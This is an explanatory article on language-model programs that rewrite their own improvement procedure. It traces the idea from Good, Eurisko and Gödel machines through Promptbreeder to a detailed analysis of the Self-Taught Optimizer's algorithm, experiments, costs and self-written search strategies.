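# Language-model programs that rewrite their own improvement procedure

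## Self-improving programs before language models wrote code

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that a program that improves other programs could also improve itself, which would make it better at improving both. The idea dates back to the 1960s, and since 2023 researchers have built small working versions around language models. A toy example is enough to introduce the vocabulary they use.

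A short program can send a language model the text of a sorting routine and ask for ten better versions. It then runs all ten, discards any that sort incorrectly and keeps the fastest of the rest. The process becomes recursive when someone gives the program its own source code to improve in the same way.

A *language model* is a trained neural network that takes text and produces text, which in this subject is mostly program code. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they hold what the network has learned. In the sorting example the model has *fixed weights*, so every request goes to the same network. Only the *scaffold* changes, which is the ordinary code that determines when to call the model, what prompt to send and how to use the output. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent papers call the scaffold a "harness".

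The sorting program is also an *improver*, a term that Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, define formally. A task consists of a starting solution *s* and a *utility* *u*, a function that gives any solution a score. An improver *I* takes both, calls the language model *L* and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much greater than u(s)

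For a sorting routine the utility can simply be speed. Speed would be a poor score for the improver itself, since an improver that finishes quickly and returns bad routines is worthless. Zelikman and colleagues therefore score an improver by its products. They run it on every task in a collection *D* and average the results:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

This average is the *meta-utility*. It makes self-improvement another task, in which the starting solution is the improver's own source code and the score is û. A person writes the first version, called the *seed improver*.

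Timings are noisy, so the fastest time among ten routines is partly due to luck. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) works out an extreme case, in which a loop tries 99 useless changes and adopts each one that beats the best score so far. If the measurement errors are independent, the loop will adopt 4.2 of these changes on average. If the errors are also normally distributed, the recorded score will climb by about two and a half standard deviations of the noise, while real performance stays the same. *Held-out tasks* protect against this because they are used only to check the result, not to choose changes, settings or stopping points.

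### What the procedure can edit

The plain sorting program is a fixed procedure that improves solutions. Its routines get faster, but it works on each one in the same way.

A fixed procedure can also improve agents. An agent is a language model in a scaffold that carries out a task over many steps, such as repairing a bug by reading files, editing them and running tests. The procedure rewrites the agent but not its own code, so the system is less recursive than it looks, even though the agent is itself a program that calls a language model.

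A procedure edits itself only when the code it can change includes its own. Even then, the language model usually stays the same, which is why Zelikman and colleagues do not call their system full recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues note that an editable improver may be no more effective than a fixed one. Zelikman and colleagues add that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks may be no better at improving itself.

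### Four claims about improvement

People who report on these systems often run four claims together. Chen and colleagues separate them by the evidence each one needs. (They also list a fifth, repeatability, which means that the whole process produces gains again when someone reruns it from the start.)

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Better final product | The last system outperforms the first | Scores for both on held-out tasks, at equal budgets |
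| Accumulating gains | Performance rises over successive rounds | A held-out score for each round, on the same tasks |
| Better improver | A later improver gets more out of the same material than an earlier one | A same-start comparison |
| Compounding | Such advantages recur and grow | Repeated same-start comparisons, with the total cost |

A *same-start comparison* gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting material and equal budgets, then scores their outputs. The *improver gain* is the later improver's score minus the earlier one's.

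Suppose the sorting program runs every night on the routine it produced the night before. The routine may keep getting faster for weeks, but the program does not get better at improving it, because the program's own code never changes. Rising scores alone therefore cannot show that an improver has improved. An improver can also get better while the nightly gains shrink, if the routine is approaching the limit of how fast sorting can go.

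### Good's argument and Lenat's rules

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better machines. The argument is informal, as Schmidhuber (2017) notes. It includes no procedure for designing the successor and does not specify how much better each successor would be, so the improvements could become ever smaller or lead to an intelligence explosion. It also starts with a machine that already outdoes every human designer, whereas everyone who has tried to build such a process has had to start with something much weaker.

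Douglas Lenat of Stanford University developed AM, a program that discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to identify promising changes. AM stalled when it reached new fields for which it had no suitable heuristics. The apparent solution was to let the program discover heuristics the way it discovered mathematics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown admit that this turned out to be much harder than they had first realised.

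In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained that a small change to the Lisp code of a useful mathematical function often yields another useful function, because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. The same kind of change to a useful heuristic almost always yielded a rule that was useless or worse. Lenat responded with a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of named slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that small edits usually produced a meaningful variant. Eurisko, the program he built on this language, treated heuristics as concepts like any others. It handled rules about rules the same way as rules about numbers or ships, so a heuristic could rewrite a heuristic.

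This worked up to a point. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered another thousand concepts, 200 of which were interesting. Those 200 included eleven valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. Eurisko also designed the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. After each simulated battle, it compared the two fleets, formed rules that would have favoured the winner, and used the surviving rules to guide the next design. One such rule was to go almost, but not quite, to the extreme. Accordingly, the 1981 fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

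Lenat stored Eurisko's control loop as editable data so that the program could rewrite it, but he reports that such rewriting "always resulted in bugs". Eurisko could add rules, but it could not usefully change the loop that picked and ran them.

Eurisko also depended heavily on its author. During the fleet work, Lenat reviewed the output after about every twelve hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win and the program 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1987, take this as evidence that the program had no reliable internal way to tell good rules from bad. Lenat's involvement also makes the record hard to interpret. If Eurisko's later rules were better than its earlier ones, the program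 may have become better at writing rules, or the improvement may have come from Lenat's regular deletions.

### Proof in place of judgement

Schmidhuber's criticism comes from his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987), which drew some of its ideas from Eurisko. He argued that a learning system should solve each problem and also improve its strategy for solving it, then improve how it makes those improvements, and so on. Strategies would work on themselves, and evolutionary pressure would determine which survived. One design applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, to itself. Schmidhuber reported that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the time were too weak to make one likely.

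In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a far stricter test for self-modification. His program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who built formal statements that refer to themselves.

1. The machine starts with two pieces of software, a problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher.
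2. The initial code includes a set of axioms. These describe how the hardware behaves at each step, what each operation costs, what anyone knows in advance about the environment, the laws of arithmetic and probability, and the initial program itself. They also state the utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life.
3. The proof searcher systematically runs small programs that write proofs. Each of them can also put forward a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
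4. A proof triggers a rewrite only if it ends in a *target theorem*, which concerns some time t in the near future and has the form: u(run switchprog at t) > u(do not run it at t).
5. If the searcher finds such a proof before t arrives, the machine runs switchprog, which may overwrite everything in the software, the proof searcher included.

The condition is demanding because the right-hand side of that inequality covers a machine that does not switch but keeps searching, and that machine may find a better rewrite later. A proof of the target theorem must therefore show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for any later one. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every such change globally optimal, given the axioms and assuming they are consistent. The utility also counts reward up to the end of the machine's life, so it includes the rewrite's effect on later rewrites. A change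 that sped up the problem solver but badly impaired the proof searcher would pass only if the net effect were beneficial. No later system described here offers a guarantee of this kind.

Some rewrites would be easy to prove worthwhile, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes only a few steps to install. Most useful changes are much harder to prove worthwhile. Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can never make some good rewrites. In practice the limit is tighter, because a real machine can only make rewrites whose value it can prove with the time and memory it has.

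The time the search takes is a separate problem. The initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of running time that falls exponentially with the program's length. Schmidhuber shows that the searcher needs at most a constant factor more time than the fastest suitable proof-writing program, but the constant is the inverse of that program's share. If the language has 50 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the factor is 50 to the power of 20, or about 10^34. The machine could in principle switch to a faster searcher early in its run, but the slow searcher would first have to find the proof that justifies the switch.

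Schmidhuber responded to the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard by arguing that important proofs already relied on automated search and that people face the same limits as machines. That is a reasonable reply about proof search, but a stronger prover does not supply missing axioms. To prove that a reworded request will get better code out of a language model, a program would need premises that imply a statement about the output of an enormous neural network, and nobody knows how to write those premises down. Schmidhuber's conclusion leaves open which theorems one should add as axioms to make a practical machine.

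He also suggests that the limits of proof need not worry anyone, because people cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This is the weakest step in his argument, because engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after trying them and measuring the results.

### Prompts that rewrite prompts

Measuring edits is useful only if some of them are worth measuring, and Eurisko's history shows how hard those were to find. Language models made them easier to find. Ren and colleagues observe that earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, whereas a language model can propose changes in ordinary language, where a much larger share of the candidates makes sense.

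An early system to turn this on the improvement procedure itself came from Google DeepMind in September 2023. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved prompts, the instructions that precede a question to a language model. Promptbreeder keeps a population of units, each typically holding two *task-prompts*, which help the model answer questions, and one *mutation-prompt*, which tells the model how to alter a task-prompt. If P is a task-prompt and M a mutation-prompt, the model receives the two joined together and writes the new task-prompt:

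P′ = LLM(M + P)

The mutation-prompts evolve by the same device. A *hyper-mutation prompt* H, which reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", goes in front of M, and the model writes a new mutation-prompt:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

Promptbreeder then immediately applies M′ to the unit's task-prompt, so a bad mutation-prompt produces a bad descendant. It selects units by tournament, drawing two, scoring their task-prompts on a random batch of 100 training questions, and overwriting the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. The main runs used 50 units and typically lasted 20 to 30 generations.

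Promptbreeder's evolved prompts performed well for their time. With Google's PaLM 2-L as the model, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using prompts without worked examples. A rival optimiser with a single fixed mutation-prompt had reached 80.2%. On ETHOS, a hate-speech recognition test, the evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a human-written prompt.

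Fernando and colleagues tested how much rewriting the mutation-prompts contributed by freezing them. Whenever the system would have rewritten a mutation-prompt, it made an ordinary change to a task-prompt instead. They compared these runs with runs of the complete system at the same reduced size, 10 units and 200 evaluations per dataset. Freezing the mutation-prompts lowered performance in most cases. On every dataset, however, the largest loss came from removing the opening step, in which the model restates the problem description in many different ways.

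In a further test, Fernando and colleagues ran the system on ETHOS with a deliberately vague problem description, "Solve the Problem". The complete system scored 81.6%. With frozen mutation-prompts, no variety among the starting mutation-prompts and no restated task-prompts, it scored 68.7%. Letting the mutation-prompts evolve again raised this to 70.4%, restoring their initial variety raised it to 73.7%, and restoring the restated task-prompts added the last 7.9 points. Evolving the mutation-prompts, which is the self-referential step, thus accounts for 1.7 of the 12.9 points. The split might differ if the parts were restored in another order, and the figures have no error bars, so the 1.7 points could be noise. Removing a mutation that has the model infer an instruction from a correct worked answer lowered the score far more, to 64.6%.

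Promptbreeder's ablation compares a run in which the mutation-prompts can change with a run in which they cannot. Letting them change seems to have helped a little. But the ablation never applies early and late mutation-prompts to the same task-prompts, so it remains uncertain whether the mutation-prompts became better at improving task-prompts.

Promptbreeder also could not change much of its own improvement procedure. People wrote the hyper-mutation prompt, the nine kinds of mutation and the tournament, and none of these changed during a run. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder adapts the content of its prompts but not the prompting algorithm. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which appeared in the same year, wrote that algorithm as a short program and had the program improve itself.

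## The Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023: the algorithm and its results

Zelikman and colleagues, three of the four at Microsoft Research, began the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) with an improver of about twenty lines of Python. They gave the improver its own source code to improve, did the same with the resulting program, and continued for several rounds. Most of the experiments used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023.

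### The update rule

STOP gives the task of raising the meta-utility û to the improver it already has. If I₀ is the seed improver and I_t is the improver after t rounds, the rule is

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The previous improver appears twice on the right-hand side: outside the brackets as a running program that calls the language model L and chooses among the answers, and inside them as the string of source code that this program works on. Round 1 runs the seed on its own source code, and round 2 does the same with I₁. The experimenter sets the number of rounds, T, beforehand.

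In round 1, the human-written improver I₀ produces I₁, so a gain from I₀ to I₁ is not yet evidence that recursion works. A machine-written improver first does the improving in round 2, when I₁ produces I₂.

What matters in the end is how well an improver does on tasks it has not met before. Zelikman and colleagues define this as the expected utility over a distribution 𝒟 of tasks:

ū(I) = E[u(I(u, s, L))], for a task (u, s) drawn from 𝒟

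The algorithm cannot compute ū directly, so it uses û, the average over a finite collection of tasks. Zelikman and colleagues call the whole search "pre-optimization". It takes a lot of computation, but it only has to run once, and the resulting improver can then be used on many tasks.

### The seed improver

The seed, which Zelikman and colleagues print in full, does four things.

1. It builds a message out of the current solution, the text of the score function and a short instruction. The instruction asks the model to be creative and to make its main change novel and non-trivial, first proposing an idea and then implementing it.
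2. It sends a batch of identical copies of this message to the model, as many as the limit on answers per request allows. The temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary, is 0.7.
3. It extracts the program from each answer.
4. It scores every new program with the utility and returns the one with the highest score.

The fourth step can return a solution worse than the one the seed started from, because the seed compares the new programs only with one another.

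Zelikman and colleagues deliberately kept the seed simple. When an improver works on itself, its prompt contains code that contains another prompt, and a long prompt would make this nesting worse and cost more. They also wanted to leave room for the model's own ideas, so they tried several wordings and chose the one that drew the most novel proposals from GPT-4. They had therefore done some of the search for a good improver by hand before round 1.

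The seed improver returns a program taken from a single language-model answer, so that program cannot be longer than the model's maximum answer length. Its successors can exceed this limit by assembling a program from several answers.

### What goes into the prompt

Every improver receives the utility both as a function and as text. It calls the function to score candidates and includes the text in the prompt, so that the model has a description of what raises the score and of any limits on running time or the number of calls.

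Zelikman and colleagues first wrote those limits into the seed's prompt, but each round rewrites that prompt along with the rest of the code, and later improvers dropped the limits. The utility description is a better place for them because the improver cannot edit it, though the limits are then separate from the code being revised and the model may attend to them less. When Zelikman and colleagues described the utility in plain English instead of source code, non-trivial improvements became rarer. The description does not have to match the real function exactly. For example, they hid irrelevant logging code and random seeds, and showed a simplified version of the time limit.

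When the improver works on itself, the prompt contains the improver's source code, with placeholders where a task and its solution would go, and a description of the meta-utility. The description shows a loop that applies an improver to a starting program and averages the scores. The loop imports the starting program and the scoring code from other files, so the description shows neither. Zelikman and colleagues call this a "grey-box" description.

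The prompt does not identify the task, so GPT-4 cannot write tricks for that task into the improver. This only partly protects against overfitting. The meta-utility still runs every candidate improver on that task, so a change that happens to suit it will score higher than one that would work better on other tasks.

### Learning parity with noise

The main test task was *learning parity with noise*. Each puzzle has a hidden subset of bit positions. The correct label of a bit string is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. A program receives labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and must predict the correct labels of new strings.

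Here is a tiny example with four bits, in which the hidden subset consists of positions 1 and 3:

| String | Ones in positions 1 and 3 | Correct label | Label the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0101 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |

If all the labels were correct, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, would find the subset. With one wrong label in the last column, it finds position 2 alone. That subset fits all four strings, but it is entirely different from the correct one and predicts 1 for the new string 1110, whose correct label is 0. For long strings, computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method can find the correct subset from such noisy labels.

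The puzzles in the experiments had strings of 10 bits, and each position had a 30% chance of belonging to the hidden subset. A program received 100 labelled strings, about 5% of them mislabelled, and had to label 20 new ones. Brute force is enough at this size, because there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets and a program can count how many of the 100 labels each one matches. The right subset matches about 95 and a wrong one about 50, so the right one nearly always has the most matches. Random guessing scores 50%, and a good program can get close to 100%.

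Zelikman and colleagues chose the task because it is difficult, quick to score, and has fewer solutions online than better-known problems. They decided against standard coding benchmarks because an answer to a single problem is either right or wrong, which gives a very noisy score, and running a whole benchmark for every candidate improver would have cost too much.

### One round and its cost

For the parity task, the utility u is a program's average accuracy over 20 puzzles. The collection D consists of five identical copies of the task, because the same improver can do well or badly depending on which answers the model happens to give. The first round then goes like this:

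1. The seed I₀ builds its usual message, with its own source code as the solution and the description of û as the score function.
2. GPT-4 returns several new improvers, say six.
3. I₀ calls û on each of the six. For each one, û runs the candidate improver five times on the same simple parity program, which relies on random sampling.
4. In each run the candidate sends its own requests to GPT-4, this time for better parity programs. One answer might use Gaussian elimination and fail whenever a label is wrong, while another might count matches over all 1,024 subsets. The candidate picks a program by its own method, and û measures that program's accuracy.
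5. û averages the five accuracies, and I₀ returns the candidate with the highest average. This is I₁.

GPT-4 thus writes improvers in step 2 and parity programs in step 4, and the costs of the two levels multiply. The meta-utility description that Zelikman and colleagues print gives an idea of the numbers. It allows an improver six requests to the model per run, with up to six answers each, which makes 36 answers. The seed uses only one request, and so only six answers. The cost of a round depends on how much of the allowance the improvers use:

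| Situation | Candidate improvers | Answers needed to score each one | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed is in charge and its candidates sample as little as it does | 6 | 5 × 6 = 30 | 6 + 180 = 186 |
| The seed is in charge and its candidates use their full allowance | 6 | 5 × 36 = 180 | 6 + 1,080 = 1,086 |
| The improver in charge and its candidates all use their full allowance | 36 | 5 × 36 = 180 | 36 + 6,480 = 6,516 |

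Doubling the allowance would roughly quadruple the last total, because it would double both the number of candidates and the computation needed to score each one. In practice, a round took about 3,000 GPT-4 calls in each run. Using the finished improver takes far less computation than finding it, which is why the search is called pre-optimization. But the method only suits tasks that a computer can score quickly and with little computation. If one evaluation of the utility took an hour, a single round could take months of machine time.

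### What the theory guarantees

STOP chooses improvers by û, although the real aim is a high ū. Zelikman and colleagues prove in an appendix that the two cannot differ much if there are enough tasks. Suppose that someone draws n tasks independently from 𝒟, that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that programs use an alphabet Σ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every improver I of at most l characters satisfies

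|û(I) − ū(I)| < ε, where ε = √[(l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For any one improver, an average over many independent tasks is very unlikely to be far from its expected value. There are only finitely many programs of length l or less, so adding up these small probabilities limits the chance that any program's average is far off. If none is off by more than ε, the improver with the best û in a set has a ū within 2ε of the best in that set.

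The guarantee is weak, however, because the number of possible programs is enormous. For improvers of up to 1,000 characters over an alphabet of 100 symbols, with δ = 0.05, getting ε down to 0.1 takes about 460,000 tasks. With five tasks, ε is about 30, which is useless for scores that can differ by at most 1. The theorem justifies the general approach but guarantees nothing useful about the actual experiments.

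The appendix does not show that I_t will be better than I_{t−1} either. A Gödel machine would need a proof of that before making the change, whereas STOP relies on measurement. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that any rewrite may make the improver worse and that further deterioration can follow.

### Results with GPT-4

Zelikman and colleagues ran the process five times with GPT-4 and tested the improvers on 50 parity puzzles not used during the improvement. The seed scored about 61%. The average score across the five runs rose over the rounds, and improvers from rounds 1 to 3 scored higher than the seed.

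Scores in individual runs did not always rise. One cause is chance, since the model's answers vary between calls. The other is that STOP selects I₁ for how well it improves parity programs, which does not necessarily make it better than the seed at improving an improver.

Zelikman and colleagues also ran two simpler methods, ten times each. The first, which they call chain-of-thought, works like the seed but requests a single answer and does not score it. The second, greedy iteration, makes as many requests as the rules allow, keeps the best program and starts again from that program until the budget runs out.

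| Method | Average score on the parity task |
|---|---|
| One answer, counting failed programs | 49.6% ± 3.5 |
| One answer, leaving out failed programs | 57.7% ± 3.0 |
| Seed improver | about 61% |
| Greedy iteration | 64.2% ± 0.9 |

A single answer from GPT-4 scored no better than guessing on average when failed programs are included. The seed improver, which asks for several answers and chooses the best, raised the score to 61%. Greedy iteration added about three points by using more of the same budget, without rewriting any improver. Roughly the first three points of any gain STOP makes over the seed could therefore come from budget that the seed leaves unused, so greedy iteration is the fairer baseline.

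Five runs on one task are also too few to draw strong conclusions about the exact shape of the curve. Zelikman and colleagues did not think the improvers STOP wrote were better than those experts could build by hand.

### Transfer to other tasks

To test whether self-improvement had done more than exploit a quirk of the parity task, Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers from the parity experiment, produced after four rounds, and applied it unchanged to five new tasks. They also ran the seed improver on those tasks from the same starting programs.

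| Task | What the program must do | Starting program | After the seed | After the rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | Construct a string of As and Bs at a given distance from another | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | Assign 15 facilities to 15 locations, given flows, distances and preferences | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | Find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
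| Maxcut | Split a network in two so that the links between the halves have the greatest total weight | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | Solve the parity puzzles with all labels correct | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The rewritten improver did better on all five tasks. The gains are hard to compare because each task has its own scale. In the 2023 version of the paper, Zelikman and colleagues gave the Maxcut results as 587.2 and 742.7, so the percentages appear to be rescaled weights rather than shares of the best possible split. Parity without noise is so close to the original task that it hardly tests transfer. The other four tasks are better evidence, though the gain on quadratic assignment was only 1.5 points.

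The winning improver uses the seed's method but generates three times as many answers, with more variety among them, which seems to explain much of its advantage. It sends three batches of requests instead of one, at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, and returns the best program from all three. Its prompt also asks for solutions that focus on different aspects of optimisation. One line is meant to adjust the temperatures in response to the scores, but it has no effect because the loop keeps using the original list.

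By a rough calculation, the extra answers alone might account for about 30 of the 54 points gained on 3-SAT. Scoring is close to all or nothing, since a program that exceeds the time limit on a single formula gets zero for the whole set. If a batch scores 100% when it contains a working program and zero otherwise, the seed's 21.2% score implies that a batch fails 78.8% of the time. Three independent batches would all fail 0.788³ = 48.9% of the time, for an average score of about 51%, which is 30 points above the seed. The rest of the gain could come from the spread of temperatures, the new prompt or luck.

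Zelikman and colleagues did not report greedy iteration on these five tasks, so the results can't directly separate the effect of a better method from that of more attempts. They also tested only one improver, chosen for its good performance, and gave no margins of error for the table. The results show that an improver selected on parity can be useful on other tasks, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4 had discovered a better way to search.

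### Weaker models

The same process made results worse, on average, with two weaker models. These were GPT-3.5, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced an improvement of at least 3%.

With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the parity task and GPT-4 scored 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious programs, which ran out of time more often. One type trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. GPT-3.5 could therefore write decent parity programs, and its ideas for better improvers were often reasonable, but its code for them was too simple or wrong.

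Zelikman and colleagues saw two kinds of failure with GPT-3.5 that they did not see with GPT-4. In the first, an improver did little damage to a parity program but wrecked its own code. One such improver replaced pieces of text at random, with a small probability for each line. If that probability were 2%, a parity program of 10 lines would be left unchanged 82% of the time, but an improver of 50 lines only 36% of the time. Such an improver could get an acceptable score on the parity task and then wreck its own code in the next round.

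In the second, the process stopped making progress. When most candidate improvers damaged the programs they worked on, one that accidentally returned its input unchanged could score highest. In the next round, it received its own code and returned that unchanged as well.

Both failures were more likely because the seed did not include its starting solution among the candidates. If it had, a round with only bad proposals could have ended with no change. Instead, the best bad proposal replaced a working improver. Keeping the old version would not have made GPT-3.5 write better improvers, but it should have prevented much of the decline, except where noisy scores caused errors.

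Mixtral declined more slowly than GPT-3.5. It was poor at improving parity programs, and its changes to the improver were mostly small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or storing results for reuse. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model available at the time. They suggested, but did not test, that a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might make up for some of a weak model's limitations.

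The same recursive procedure improved the improver with one set of fixed model weights and degraded it with two others. Recursion therefore does not produce improvement by itself, since it carries forward whatever the model contributes in each round, including mistakes.

### Skill at parity and skill at self-improvement

STOP is better designed than most later work to show that an improver has improved. Every improver starts from the same parity program and works under the same limits. Chen and colleagues examined eight well-known works that claim a better improver and found that only STOP compared an earlier improver with a later one using identical starting material and matched budgets. They classed its result as mixed, which fits the contrast between GPT-4 and the weaker models.

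The GPT-4 results are therefore evidence of an improver gain on parity programs, which is a narrower result than a gain in self-improvement. Measuring a gain in self-improvement would require giving I₀ and I₃ the same improver to work on, such as the seed, and comparing the meta-utilities of the two products. Zelikman and colleagues did not report such a test. They relied on the intuition that a program good at improving ordinary solutions is more likely to be a good scaffold in general, and so to be good at improving itself. That is plausible, but the random replacements in the GPT-3.5 runs are a clear case of one skill without the other.

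Their appendix contains a score that would reward both. It concerns a *maximiser* M, which is like an improver but needs no starting solution. If ũ(M) is its average score on ordinary tasks, the new score is

u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ

The recursive definition works like a series of coin tosses. On heads, the maximiser does an ordinary task and gets the score; on tails, it produces a new maximiser, and another toss decides what that one has to do. With λ = ½, half of the weight falls on M's own performance at ordinary tasks, a quarter on that of the maximiser it writes, an eighth on that of the next one, and so on. A program that was good at parity but produced bad successors would therefore lose points.

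Zelikman and colleagues note that a score covering both skills takes more resources to evaluate, and they did not use this score in their experiments. It would not guarantee progress either. They point out that a maximiser that reproduces itself perfectly might be good or bad, since only the seed directs the process towards high scores rather than low ones.

The experiments also lack a control that would isolate the contribution of recursion. The seed improver could do the rewriting in every round, so that only the program being rewritten changes: J_t = I₀(û, J_{t−1}, L), with J₀ = I₀. The first round would be the same as in STOP. If later rounds produced improvers as good as STOP's, then using each rewritten improver to produce the next one would have added nothing. Without that comparison, several rounds of ordinary search by a fixed program could explain the rising average.

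Compounding is even harder to establish from these data, because some of the easiest gains are available only once. The seed leaves most of its allowance unused, so a rewrite that uses all of it can be a real improvement, but the next rewrite cannot repeat it. Such gains would produce a curve that rises and then levels off, even if every change were sensible.

No one seems to have published a rerun of STOP with a model from 2025 or 2026, although the code is public. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a related experiment on another system, in which an original and a rewritten improver received the same material and budget. The rewritten one added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Repeating STOP's parity experiment would probably be uninformative today. A current model could well respond to the first request with a program that checks all 1,024 subsets. The seed improver would then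 score nearly 100%, leaving a rewritten one almost nothing to gain. A useful rerun would need tasks on which the new model's first attempts still score well below the maximum.

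## The search strategies that the Self-Taught Optimizer wrote for itself

The seed improver prompts GPT-4 for one batch of programs and returns the best. Most of the improvers GPT-4 proposed as replacements work in several steps, so later requests can build on earlier answers. Zelikman and colleagues describe six such strategies and include example code in an appendix. The ideas are usually sensible, but the code often omits what makes them work.

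### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of promising solutions, say three. It makes several variations on each, keeps the best three of the results and repeats. This takes more computation than refining a single solution, but the search can recover if the solution that looked best early on stops improving. GPT-4 used beam search more than any other strategy.

The simpler of two printed versions asks GPT-4 for ten programs at a temperature of 0.9 and keeps the best three. It then requests five refinements of each at a temperature of 0.4 and returns the best of the 15. The refinement prompt omits the score function, so GPT-4 has no description of what would count as a refinement. The other version repeats the score function in every prompt and multiplies the temperature by 0.6 after each round, which moves the search from varied ideas to small adjustments. It also limits itself to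 five requests, but sends seven because it checks the count before sending three at once.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of solutions and favours the high-scoring ones as parents. It combines pairs of parents (crossover), makes small random changes to their offspring (mutation) and repeats this for many generations. In the textbook case each solution is a string of bits, and any string of bits is a valid solution, but almost any random change to program text breaks it. Lenat had run into a similar problem with Eurisko's heuristics.

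Many of GPT-4's genetic algorithms did not account for this. In one printed example, every character has a 5% chance of turning into a random lower-case letter. A 200-character program would get about ten random letters per generation, with about a 1 in 28,500 chance of getting none. Crossover cuts two programs at a random character and joins the pieces. The offspring then replace their parents, so the working programs that GPT-4 wrote at the start are soon lost.

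The versions with a real chance of working used the language model to make the changes. In one, crossover joins two programs at a random line, and GPT-4 then improves the result and can repair anything the join broke. Parents and offspring compete for ten places, so weak offspring don't replace better parents. But ten generations of ten offspring, plus the starting population, take 110 answers, about three times the 36 allowed in the printed meta-utility description. Another version has GPT-4 do the crossover as well, which is a better idea, but the code mishandles its variables and would crash in the first generation.

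### Improving one function at a time

Suppose a program consists of four functions, and GPT-4 gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A whole attempt then works 1 time in 16, and four attempts include at least one working program 23% of the time. But four attempts also provide four versions of each function, and at least one of those versions is right with probability 15/16. A search that can mix functions from different attempts can therefore assemble a working program (15/16)⁴ = 77% of the time.

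| Attempts | At least one whole program works | The parts can make a working program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 23% | 77% |
| 8 | 40% | 98% |
| 16 | 64% | over 99.9% |

*Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) has a language model split a problem into described functions and write several versions of each, then searches for a combination that passes the tests. Four versions of each of four functions make 4⁴ = 256 programs to test, although the model has only written the equivalent of four. This is useful when testing takes little compute. With Codex, an OpenAI model for code, Parsel solved 25.5% of a set of competition-level programming problems, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. When Codex received the same plans but wrote whole programs directly, with the same budget, it solved only 6% of a sample of 100 problems.

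GPT-4's version of the idea finds each function in the original program, requests four replacements for it and tests each one inside the whole program. But it always puts the replacement into the original program instead of the best one so far, so the result differs from the original in at most one function. The search therefore loses the advantage shown in the table, because it can't combine improvements to different functions, and it could never fix a program in which all four functions were broken.

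A simpler version of this approach leaves the program whole and varies the prompt. The printed example uses five hints, each directing GPT-4 to one topic: loops, data structures, function calls, parallel execution or memory use. This code has no comparable flaw, but it still generates only one batch of candidates and returns the best one.

### Simulated annealing and temperature

A search that only accepts improvements can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse solution. If the score changes by Δ, which is negative for a worse solution, the probability of acceptance is

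e^(Δ/T)

The number T, also called the temperature, starts high and gradually falls. A higher T makes the search more likely to accept a worse solution, so the search becomes more selective over time. Similarly, a higher sampling temperature in a language model makes the choice of each word more random. Zelikman and colleagues think that GPT-4 drew on this analogy, and the program it wrote uses one number for both temperatures.

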